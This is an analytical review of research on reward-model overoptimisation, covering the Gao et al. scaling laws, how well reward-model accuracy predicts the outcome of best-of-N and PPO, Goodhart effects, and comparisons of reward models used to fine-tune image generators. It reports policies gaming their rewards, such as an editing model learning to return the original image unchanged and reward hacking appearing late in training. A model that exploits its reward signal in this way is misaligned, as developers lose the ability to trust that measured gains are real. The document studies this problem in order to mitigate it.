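Theory shows that an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers need the true reward at every stage of many training runs, and paying people to judge so many outputs is expensive. Researchers who work on language models avoid the cost by letting a large reward model, called the gold model, stand in for people:

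1. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and the gold model scores both. The answer with the higher score counts as preferred.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from human ones.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxy's score alone.
4. The gold model scores the policy's answers throughout. By definition, its score is the true reward.

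The gold model is normally much larger than the proxies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, it has 7 billion parameters and the smallest proxies have about 70 million. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the gap between real reward models and human preferences, which are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

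### How the true reward rises and falls

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs and held out a tenth of them. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, once by best-of-N and once by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.

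With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves to the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

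The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. If a better proxy halved $\beta$, the peak gain would double to 2.5. Reaching it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so a developer using best-of-N with that proxy would never see the decline.

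The evidence for the best-of-N curve is good. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less exact, since its slope is infinite at the starting point.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all of them, but $\beta$ fell steadily with size, so the policy could move further before the true reward declined. More data also helped once there were about 2,000 pairs. Below that, proxies were barely better than chance. Repeating the same pairs didn't help. The held-out loss, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 pairs, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different pairs.

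Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this, and the comparison used best-of-1,000 sampling, not reinforcement learning.

Adding a KL penalty gave the policy a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher true reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

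In these experiments, PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method can't serve as a limit for the other.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a judge that reasons before it answers. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under that judge but fell from 803 to 502 under the gold model. On the usual Elo scale, a fall of 301 points means the gold model would prefer the later policy to the earlier one in about 15% of comparisons. Judges trained for the task led to a higher peak true reward than off-the-shelf judges.

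### Does pair accuracy predict the outcome?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. They measured a proxy's accuracy as its agreement with the gold model on answer pairs from RewardBench.

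To measure the outcome, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward when optimising the proxy}}{\text{gain in true reward when optimising the gold model}}$$

If the gains are 1.4 and 2.0, the proxy delivered 70% of what was possible. The table shows how well accuracy predicted this share.

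| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The value in the last row is 1 if the most accurate proxy always produces the best policy and 0.5 if it always produces the second best. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would give 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often doesn't pick the best proxy, especially for PPO.

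Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations between 0.6 and 0.75. Their more important finding is that proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Correlations also depend on how much the candidates differ, and flipping labels easily makes some reward models much worse than others. In a further best-of-N experiment without flipped labels, the correlation was much lower for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. This may be because the accuracies in the first group were so close together. A developer choosing between two good reward models also has to compare accuracies that are close.

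They also repeated the PPO experiment with different KL penalties. The rank correlation was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40. These differences are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the correlation may vary by more than 0.1 between repeats. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, and its correlation was 0.61.

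### Which test sets predicted better

How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended on the quality of the answers in the test pairs. Pairs of a middling answer and a poor one worked better for best-of-N, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one worked better for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO changes the policy more, so the proxy has to order good answers correctly. A test that pairs the best image with the worst, as HPDv3++ does, leaves out the comparisons that mattered most for PPO.

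Which model wrote the test answers mattered less. Answers from the policy's original model gave a correlation of 0.65 for PPO, against 0.53 to 0.61 for answers from other sources, but they gave the lowest correlation of all for best-of-N. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on other models' outputs can mislead. However, Wen and colleagues' reward models differed through flipped labels, which probably lower accuracy on every model's answers at once, so the experiment offered few chances to observe a proxy that was good on other models' answers and bad on the policy's.

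Three further results are useful for anyone building a test set:

- **Prompts.** For best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. For PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts was a poor guide to the outcome on them, at 0.15.
- **Answers per prompt.** Using five answers instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget of human comparisons, extra answers helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.
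- **Calibration.** How well the score differences matched the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model was almost unrelated to the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

### What regressional Goodhart explains

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest version is called regressional Goodhart. It assumes that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise:

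$$r = r^* + z$$

An output with a very high proxy score probably has both a good true reward and lucky noise. If both follow normal distributions around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$, the expected true reward of an output with proxy score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

When the two spreads are equal, on average half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. For example, outputs that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, only 2 points above the mean in true reward.

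The same assumptions also determine pair accuracy. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it has a closed form. At accuracy $a$, the fraction of the proxy gain that is real is $\sin^2(\pi(a - \tfrac12))$. With best-of-N, the true gain is the square root of that fraction times the gain a perfect reward model would achieve with the same N.

| Pair accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real | Share of a perfect reward model's gain |
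|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If this were a complete account, accuracy would be an excellent guide. A reward model with 70% accuracy would achieve more than half of the possible improvement, and the expected true reward would always rise with the proxy reward, so more optimisation would never do harm.

The declines that Gao and colleagues measured therefore need another explanation. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They interpret part of the gap between proxy and true reward in the $\alpha$ term as regressional, and most of the $\beta$ term as extremal.

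Wen and colleagues' best-of-N curves support this. The true reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was the one with no flipped labels, but it fell for nearly all of them when the gold model was the one with 15% flipped labels. These included proxies with accuracy similar to those in the first case. Accuracy can be used to estimate the regressional loss, but not when the true reward will start to fall.

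### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

For tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, researchers can measure the true reward without a gold model by counting correct answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used such tasks to test whether their benchmark predicts results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

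The benchmark score predicted best-of-N results very well. Across 113 reward models, it had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven sets of tasks when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

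| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with deliberately flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

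Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point range in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Over all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72, but most of that comes from the worst reward model. Without it, the correlation is about 0.21, so the benchmark was useful for ruling out unusable reward models but not for ranking the decent ones.

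The last row is the most surprising. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 answers, yet PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. It could evidently rank the original policy's answers, so the problem must have arisen during PPO training. Malik and colleagues attribute it to the reward model and policy having different base models. Tulu and Llama Instruct are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training was apparently enough. The gap remained when they weakened the KL penalty, but the evidence comes from three reward models, and nobody has established the mechanism. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe onto their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

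### What carries over to images

The regressional argument follows from arithmetic on noisy scores, so it applies to images as much as to text. The rise and fall of the true reward probably carries over too, as does the finding that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't carry over, because image generators have different outputs and training algorithms. The exploits will also differ, since an image generator can't raise its reward by making its outputs longer.

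A gold model's labels also have no human noise, so accuracy against them means something different from accuracy against human labels. For example, if an image reward model agrees with 70% of human labels, 80% of those labels are correct, and the errors are independent, then the model orders 83% of pairs correctly. Its share of a perfect reward model's gain is then 87%, not the 59% implied by taking the 70% at face value. Noise in the training labels seems to matter less for the general pattern, since Aouad and colleagues found similarly slow growth with more data when about a third of the labels were flipped.

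Gold models also have faults. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Their gold model scored a rambling answer about potholes higher (0.55) than the correct answer, "A sponge" (0.48). If the proxy shares such faults, the measured true reward will overstate how well people would rate the outputs.

The base-model effect is hard to apply to image generators. Most image reward models are built from CLIP or a vision-language model, while the policy is a diffusion or flow model, so the two almost never share a base. If the effect is general, it harms most image training runs. DiT-Reward is built from an image generator, so it would allow a direct test.

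Some researchers have already used known rewards with image generators. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that rates an image's beauty, as the true reward. The proxy is trained on a fixed set of scored images and is simpler than the predictor, so that the proxy can't copy it perfectly. The method then lowers the proxy's scores where they are uncertain. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) argues that the policy should stay close to the original training data, where learned rewards tend to be accurate.

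*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also treats an aesthetic score as the true reward, but updates the proxy during training. In each of four rounds, the policy generates new images, the true reward scores them, and the proxy learns from those scores before training continues. The rounds use 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 scores, 15,360 in total. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true reward, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to $d$.

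These image experiments compare fine-tuning methods rather than reward models of different accuracy, and their proxies are trained on scores instead of preference pairs. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiment, the proxy and the true reward both compute their scores from an image's CLIP features, so neither can detect a flaw that those features don't capture. An image version of Wen and colleagues' experiment could use a large model such as HPSv3 as the gold model, train several smaller proxies built on a different network using its labels, and run Flow-GRPO against each proxy.

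## Training runs with image generators in which only the reward model changes

The most direct test of pair accuracy is to fine-tune one image generator several times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the reward model. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 include such comparisons. Luo and colleagues trained an image editor using EditScore, GPT-4.1 and two open vision-language models in turn as the reward model. Wang and colleagues compared RationalRewards with its teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, and with reward models that return only a number. The HPSv3++ developers compared their model with HPSv3, and *DiT-Reward* did the same with its own.

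The other two studies are *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *Trust Your Critic* built two 8-billion-parameter reward models called FIRM, one for generation and one for editing, and compared them with general Qwen3-VL judges. In *RewardHarness*, which used no preference training, a language model wrote guidelines for judging edits and refined them on 100 labelled examples, and a general vision-language model then followed the guidelines.

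Four of the studies use Flow-GRPO. Wang et al. and Zhao et al. use DiffusionNFT or a closely related method. Like Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT generates a group of images per prompt, but it converts each image's score into a weight between 0 and 1, with above-average images getting more than 0.5. It then trains the generator towards images with high weights and away from those with low weights.

The table gives one main result per comparison. GEdit-Bench (0 to 10) and ImgEdit-Bench (1 to 5) grade edits, while UniGenBench++ and GenEval (0 to 1) check whether images match their prompts. All the benchmark grades are automated.

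| Study, generator and algorithm | Reward model | Accuracy | Before training | After training | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: OmniGen2, Flow-GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.28 | 6.22 | GEdit-Bench |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.28 | 6.42 | |
| | GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.28 | 6.73 | |
| | EditScore-7B, average of four | 72.7% | 6.28 | 6.68 | |
| The same, smaller experiment | EditScore-7B, GPT-4.1 labels | 63.7% | 6.28 | 6.375 | GEdit-Bench |
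| | EditScore-7B, GPT-5 labels | 63.8% | 6.28 | 6.292 | |
| Wang and colleagues: FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionNFT | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 60.97 | 66.53 | UniGenBench++ |
| | RationalRewards | 64.2% | 60.97 | 70.34 | |
| The same: FLUX.1 Kontext (editing) | EditReward | 67.2% | 6.51 | 6.88 | GEdit-Bench |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.3% | 6.51 | 6.82 | |
| | RationalRewards | 70.3% | 6.51 | 7.37 | |
| *HPSv3++*: Qwen-Image, Flow-GRPO | HPSv3 | 76.9% | – | preferred in 22.5% | 12 people |
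| | HPSv3++ | 86.7% | – | preferred in 77.5% | |
| *DiT-Reward*: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flow-GRPO | HPSv3 | 76.9% | 7.29 | 7.18 | GPT-5 |
| | DiT-Reward | 77.6% | 7.29 | 7.41 | |
| Zhao and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT | Qwen3-VL-8B | error 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | GenEval |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | error 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.70 | |
| | FIRM-Gen-8B | error 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.77 | |
| Zhang and colleagues: FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, Flow-GRPO | EditReward | 57.0% | 3.32 | 3.45 | ImgEdit-Bench |
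| | RewardHarness | 57.9% | 3.32 | 3.52 | |

The accuracies come from different test sets, so they are comparable only within a study. Luo and colleagues used their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues used MMRB2, and the figures for HPSv3, HPSv3++ and DiT-Reward are from HPDv3. The RewardHarness figures are for two-image comparisons on EditReward's benchmark, with both judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhao and colleagues measured how far a judge's grade was from a human grade on a scale from 1 to 5, so a lower figure is better.

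### Large differences in accuracy

Luo and colleagues' four main runs cover the widest range of reward-model accuracy, and the policies' final scores almost follow the same order. Only the top two are reversed. GPT-4.1 is 2.2 points less accurate than EditScore-7B, but the policy trained with it scored 0.05 higher. The policy trained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended slightly worse than it began. It followed instructions a little better (6.87, up from 6.72), but its visual quality fell from 7.20 to 6.86.

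On ImgEdit-Bench, training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward model raised the score from 3.40 to 3.60, compared with 3.63 for EditScore-7B and 3.66 for GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B therefore achieved 87% of EditScore-7B's gain on ImgEdit-Bench and 35% on the other benchmark. The ImgEdit-Bench result doesn't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that even the largest open models fail to provide an effective learning signal.

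GEdit-Bench may favour the two best rewards, GPT-4.1 and EditScore, because its grades normally come from GPT-4.1, which also supplied EditScore's training scores. A policy that learned GPT-4.1's grading tendencies would score higher for them. On EmuEdit, a third benchmark, image similarity rose from 0.876 before training to 0.900 with EditScore and 0.884 with GPT-4.1. But that measure normally compares the edited image with the original, so it also rises if the policy changes the image less.

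HPSv3++ is the only reward model in the table whose results were judged by people. Twelve annotators compared the two Qwen-Image policies on 100 prompts and chose the HPSv3++ image 77.5% of the time. Even if the twelve opinions on each prompt count as one, the margin of error is about eight points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the result. The annotators didn't see images from the generator before fine-tuning, so the study shows which policy people preferred but not whether either had improved.

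For three generators, the developers also published GenEval scores every 100 steps:

| Generator | Start | HPSv3, best | HPSv3, step 500 | HPSv3++, best | HPSv3++, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| SDXL | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 | 0.873 | 0.831 |

The more accurate reward model raised the peak by only 0.003 to 0.015. Its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. At step 500, the policy trained with it was ahead by 0.078 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.028 on SDXL. Gao and colleagues' larger proxy reward models had a similar effect in language models. On SDXL, both policies still ended well below the untrained generator, even the one trained with a reward model that was 86.7% accurate on HPDv3.

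CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3, even though HPSv3++ is about 15 points more accurate on text-following pairs. On FLUX.1-dev, CLIPScore fell from 0.271 to 0.246 with HPSv3++ and to 0.263 with HPSv3, and the order was the same on Qwen-Image. But CLIPScore is a rough measure, and GenEval was higher with HPSv3++ on FLUX.1-dev, so it isn't clear which policy followed prompts better.

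The study's GenEval scores can't be the standard ones, because Zhao and colleagues list SDXL at 0.55 and FLUX.1-dev at 0.66. Its starting values for SDXL on the three other metrics are identical to Qwen-Image's, which is almost certainly a copying error.

The developers trained Qwen-Image with aggressive settings. They report that the visible differences between the two reward models become less obvious with more cautious settings, closer to those of the original Flow-GRPO, so a developer who trains cautiously should expect a smaller advantage than 77.5% to 22.5%. Their published example images come from step 300, when HPSv3++ had its largest GenEval lead on Qwen-Image. That lead had disappeared by step 500.

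### Nearly equal accuracy

In the experiment closest to the question, Luo and colleagues trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same edits, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and one with scores from GPT-5. GPT-5 is the more accurate judge, but the two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%. The standard deviation of their scores was 2.868 for the GPT-4.1 version and 2.533 for the GPT-5 version. The policy trained with the GPT-4.1 version scored higher both when GPT-4.1 graded the policies (6.375 against 6.292) and when GPT-5 did (5.834 against 5.768). Luo and colleagues conclude that the variance of the reward can matter more than the accuracy of the annotator, and cite Razin and colleagues' theory in support.

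One run for each reward model isn't enough to support that conclusion. The gap of 0.083 is small even compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test edits. For another pair of policies on the same benchmark, Luo and colleagues resampled the test edits 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of about ±0.17 around the difference. If the same margin applies here, the gap is about one standard error.

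Resampling test edits also doesn't measure chance variation between training runs. Two runs with the same reward model but different random seeds would produce different policies. If the scores of such runs had a standard deviation of just 0.05, two of them would differ by at least 0.083 about a quarter of the time, and reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take roughly six runs per reward model. Using GPT-5 as a second grader helps rule out grader bias, but both graders evaluated the same two policies, so their agreement doesn't rule out chance variation in training.

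Both training runs also had little effect. The better policy scored 0.095 above the untrained generator's 6.28 and the other 0.012 above it, compared with a gain of 0.40 for the full EditScore-7B with four passes.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of RationalRewards with Qwen3-VL-32B is stronger evidence that equal accuracy can lead to different policies. The two judges' accuracies differ by 0.1 points on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, yet RationalRewards produced the better policy on all three text-to-image generators and both image editors (FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit). If the two judges were equally good rewards, RationalRewards would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five comparisons.

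The size of the lead is less certain because most of the trained policies have a published overall score on UniGenBench++ that is higher than the mean of their ten category scores. For the untrained generators, the published score equals that mean. The numbers in brackets are recalculated from the category scores. MultiReward is the numerical reward that DiffusionNFT's developers used.

| Generator | Untrained | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
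|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 (60.1) | 66.5 (64.6) | 70.3 (67.9) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 62.6 (59.6) | 66.7 (62.7) | 70.6 (65.8) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 (75.6) | 80.2 (79.6) | 82.6 (81.1) |

On the recalculated figures, RationalRewards still leads Qwen3-VL-32B in every comparison, but by 1.5 to 3.3 points instead of 2.4 to 3.9. MultiReward made all three generators worse. The paper's text gives 66.71 as the FLUX.1-dev result with Qwen3-VL-32B, but the table lists that figure for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

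The tie in accuracy may be misleading. Wang and colleagues measured it by showing the judges both images together, but during reinforcement learning each judge scored one image at a time, which RationalRewards had been explicitly trained to do. The tie also disappears on GenAI-Bench, where RationalRewards leads by 2.9 points. A test in which the judges scored images from the policy one at a time might well have predicted the winner.

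In image editing, reward-model accuracy predicted the order of the policies' scores well. EditReward and Qwen3-VL-32B are 0.1 points apart on MMRB2, and the policies trained with them scored almost the same on GEdit-Bench (6.88 and 6.82 with FLUX.1 Kontext, 7.77 and 7.79 with Qwen-Image-Edit). The policies trained with RationalRewards, which is three points more accurate, scored 7.37 and 8.29.

DiT-Reward and HPSv3 were trained on the same data and are also close in accuracy, differing by 0.7 points on HPDv3. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded images from both policies for 2,048 prompts at 18 checkpoints during training. Both graders scored DiT-Reward's policy higher at every checkpoint. On average, GPT-5 gave it 7.41 and HPSv3's policy 7.18, while Gemini gave them 7.02 and 6.61. The 18 checkpoints come from the same two runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would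 be.

The lead of DiT-Reward's policy came from visual quality, realism and detail. In prompt alignment, it was about 0.1 points behind HPSv3's policy on average and lost ground late in training. Visible reward hacking appeared around step 1,020 in both runs. GPT-5 rated HPSv3's policy lower on average than the untrained generator, which scored 7.29.

This is also the first test of whether a reward model works better when it shares its origin with the policy, as Malik and colleagues suspected for language models. DiT-Reward and the policy both started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The result fits that idea, but the two reward models also differ in size, architecture and original training. Running DiT-Reward on an unrelated generator would help separate these explanations.

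RewardHarness had the smallest measured advantage, leading EditReward by 0.9 points in two-image accuracy, or about one pair out of 133. The policy trained with RewardHarness improved by 0.20 on ImgEdit-Bench, and the one trained with EditReward improved by 0.13. With only one run each, this difference of 0.07 is too small to rank the two reward models. EditReward helped more with adding and replacing objects, while RewardHarness helped more with adjusting objects, extracting them and changing backgrounds.

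### Separating score spread from score noise

Luo and colleagues attribute a better policy to high variance, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to low variance. The two explanations are compatible because Luo and colleagues mean the spread of scores across different edits, while Wang and colleagues mainly mean the noise in repeated scores of similar images.

Wang and colleagues say MultiReward's scores have low variance because it can't tell apart the images of a capable generator. Low variance is a weakness here because the scores differ too little between images. In their training curves, RationalRewards' scores also became less spread out as training went on, as one would expect when the images in a group become more alike, but the policy trained with it kept improving.

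A single standard deviation can't separate the two quantities. If the noise is independent of the image, the variance measured across images is the sum of both parts:

$$\text{measured variance} = s^2 + n^2$$

with $s$ for the spread and $n$ for the noise, as before. The figures for the two EditScore versions fit opposite explanations:

| | GPT-4.1 labels | GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Measured standard deviation | 2.868 | 2.533 |
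| Spread, if both have noise of 1.5 | 2.44 | 2.04 |
| Noise, if both have a spread of 2.4 | 1.57 | 0.81 |

If the noise is equal, the version with GPT-4.1's labels has the clearer signal. If the spread is equal, that version is almost twice as noisy and should be the worse reward. Luo and colleagues didn't report how much the scores vary when the model scores the same edit repeatedly, so their result doesn't show which case applies.

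Flow-GRPO's normalisation makes their explanation harder to accept. It removes the scale of the scores, so multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 1.13 (the ratio of 2.868 to 2.533) would not change training. A larger standard deviation can help only if it reflects something that normalisation doesn't remove, such as less relative noise or fewer ties. For the same reason, Razin and colleagues' theory doesn't directly explain this experiment.

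Luo and colleagues provide better evidence in the same paper by varying the noise in the reward. They trained one policy with a single EditScore pass per edit and another with the average of four independent passes, which halves the noise without changing the underlying judgement. The second policy learned faster and performed better at the end of training. Averaging had raised EditScore's accuracy by 6.8 points, so accuracy also predicted this result.

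HPSv3++ is trained partly to give more varied scores to images generated from the same prompt. It also receives the current stage of reinforcement learning as an input, which widens the scores further as training proceeds. In one example, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during a run, while HPSv3's fell from 1.07 to 0.82. On Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, group normalisation would cancel any uniform widening, so HPSv3++ is more likely to have won because it ordered the images better. On SDXL, the developers used a standard deviation shared across groups, so a wider spread in one group could give that group more influence.

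### Larger judges are not always better rewards

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward model produced a better policy than using the 7-billion-parameter version, with a gain of 0.20 on GEdit-Bench. EditScore-7B produced a better policy than either, despite being about a tenth the size of the 72B model. An 8-billion-parameter EditScore built on the newer Qwen3-VL raised the score by a further 0.21, to 6.89, about the same gain as from the tenfold increase in the general judge's size.

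Zhao and colleagues' results are less favourable to size. Their 32-billion-parameter judge was closer to human grades than the 8-billion-parameter one on generated images, but it was not clearly the better reward:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.08 | 86.87 | 85.94 | 87.16 |
| TIIF | 70.17 | 75.99 | 76.43 | 77.12 |
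| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 60.71 | 67.17 | 67.79 | 69.56 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.67 | 74.50 | 73.56 | 76.22 |
| GEdit-Bench (editing) | 7.54 | 7.69 | 7.65 | 7.84 |
| ImgEdit-Bench (editing) | 4.35 | 4.36 | 4.28 | 4.42 |

Training with the smaller general judge gave better results than training with the larger one on five of the seven benchmarks, including both editing benchmarks. The ImgEdit-Bench score fell below its starting value when the larger judge was used. FIRM had the lowest error and produced the best policy throughout, though its lead over the 8-billion-parameter judge on GenEval was only 0.01.

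Some of the mismatch comes from the way error is measured. A judge that grades every image one point too high has an average error of 1.0, but it orders every pair correctly, and the extra point disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group mean. Another judge could have an error of only 0.5 and still order many close pairs wrongly. In editing, the two Qwen3-VL judges had nearly the same error, 0.87 and 0.90, so this measure could predict little difference between them.

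However, pair accuracy does no better here. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of judges, Qwen3-VL-32B is 4.7 points more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs and 5.6 points more accurate on its editing pairs. Anyone choosing between the two by MMRB2 accuracy would have picked the worse reward model on most of Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks.

### The same reward model with different settings

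Accuracy belongs to the reward model alone, but the outcome of training also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Zhao and colleagues give the most extreme example. FIRM-Edit-8B returns one score for execution, meaning how well the edit follows the instruction, and one for consistency. They tried three ways of combining these scores:

| Reward | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
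| No training | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 7.84 | 4.42 |

When execution and consistency had equal weights, the policy learned to return the original picture almost unchanged. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a copy with perfect consistency and an execution score of 0 gets a reward of 0.5. A real attempt that scores 0.5 for execution and 0.4 for consistency gets only 0.45. The last formula multiplies by the execution score, so the copy gets 0 and the attempt gets 0.38.

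The reward model and the accuracy of its two separate scores were the same in all three runs. A held-out test would reveal the fault only if it scored pairs with the combined formula and some of those pairs included an unedited copy. Developers should therefore calculate accuracy on the exact number that the training algorithm will receive.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also affects the result. Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 with EditScore-7B as the reward model, using both Flow-GRPO and TempFlow-GRPO, a variant that gives some denoising steps more weight than others. The GEdit-Bench score was 6.68 with Flow-GRPO and 7.21 with TempFlow-GRPO. This difference of 0.53 is larger than the 0.46 difference between using EditScore-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the reward model, even though the accuracies of those two models are almost 30 points apart.

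The result also varied with smaller training choices. With a fixed number of images per step, groups of 8, 12 and 16 gave 7.07, 7.21 and 6.90. Reducing the number of denoising steps in training from 20 to 12 lowered the result from 7.21 to 6.98. These are also single runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Whatever the cause, results on this benchmark can differ by 0.1 to 0.3 with the same reward model.

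### Developers testing their own models

In all six studies, the team that proposed a new reward model also ran the comparison, and its model beat the alternatives in nearly every case. Developers tend to spend more time finding good settings for their own model. Settings that suit one reward model may not suit another, so identical settings don't guarantee a fair test.

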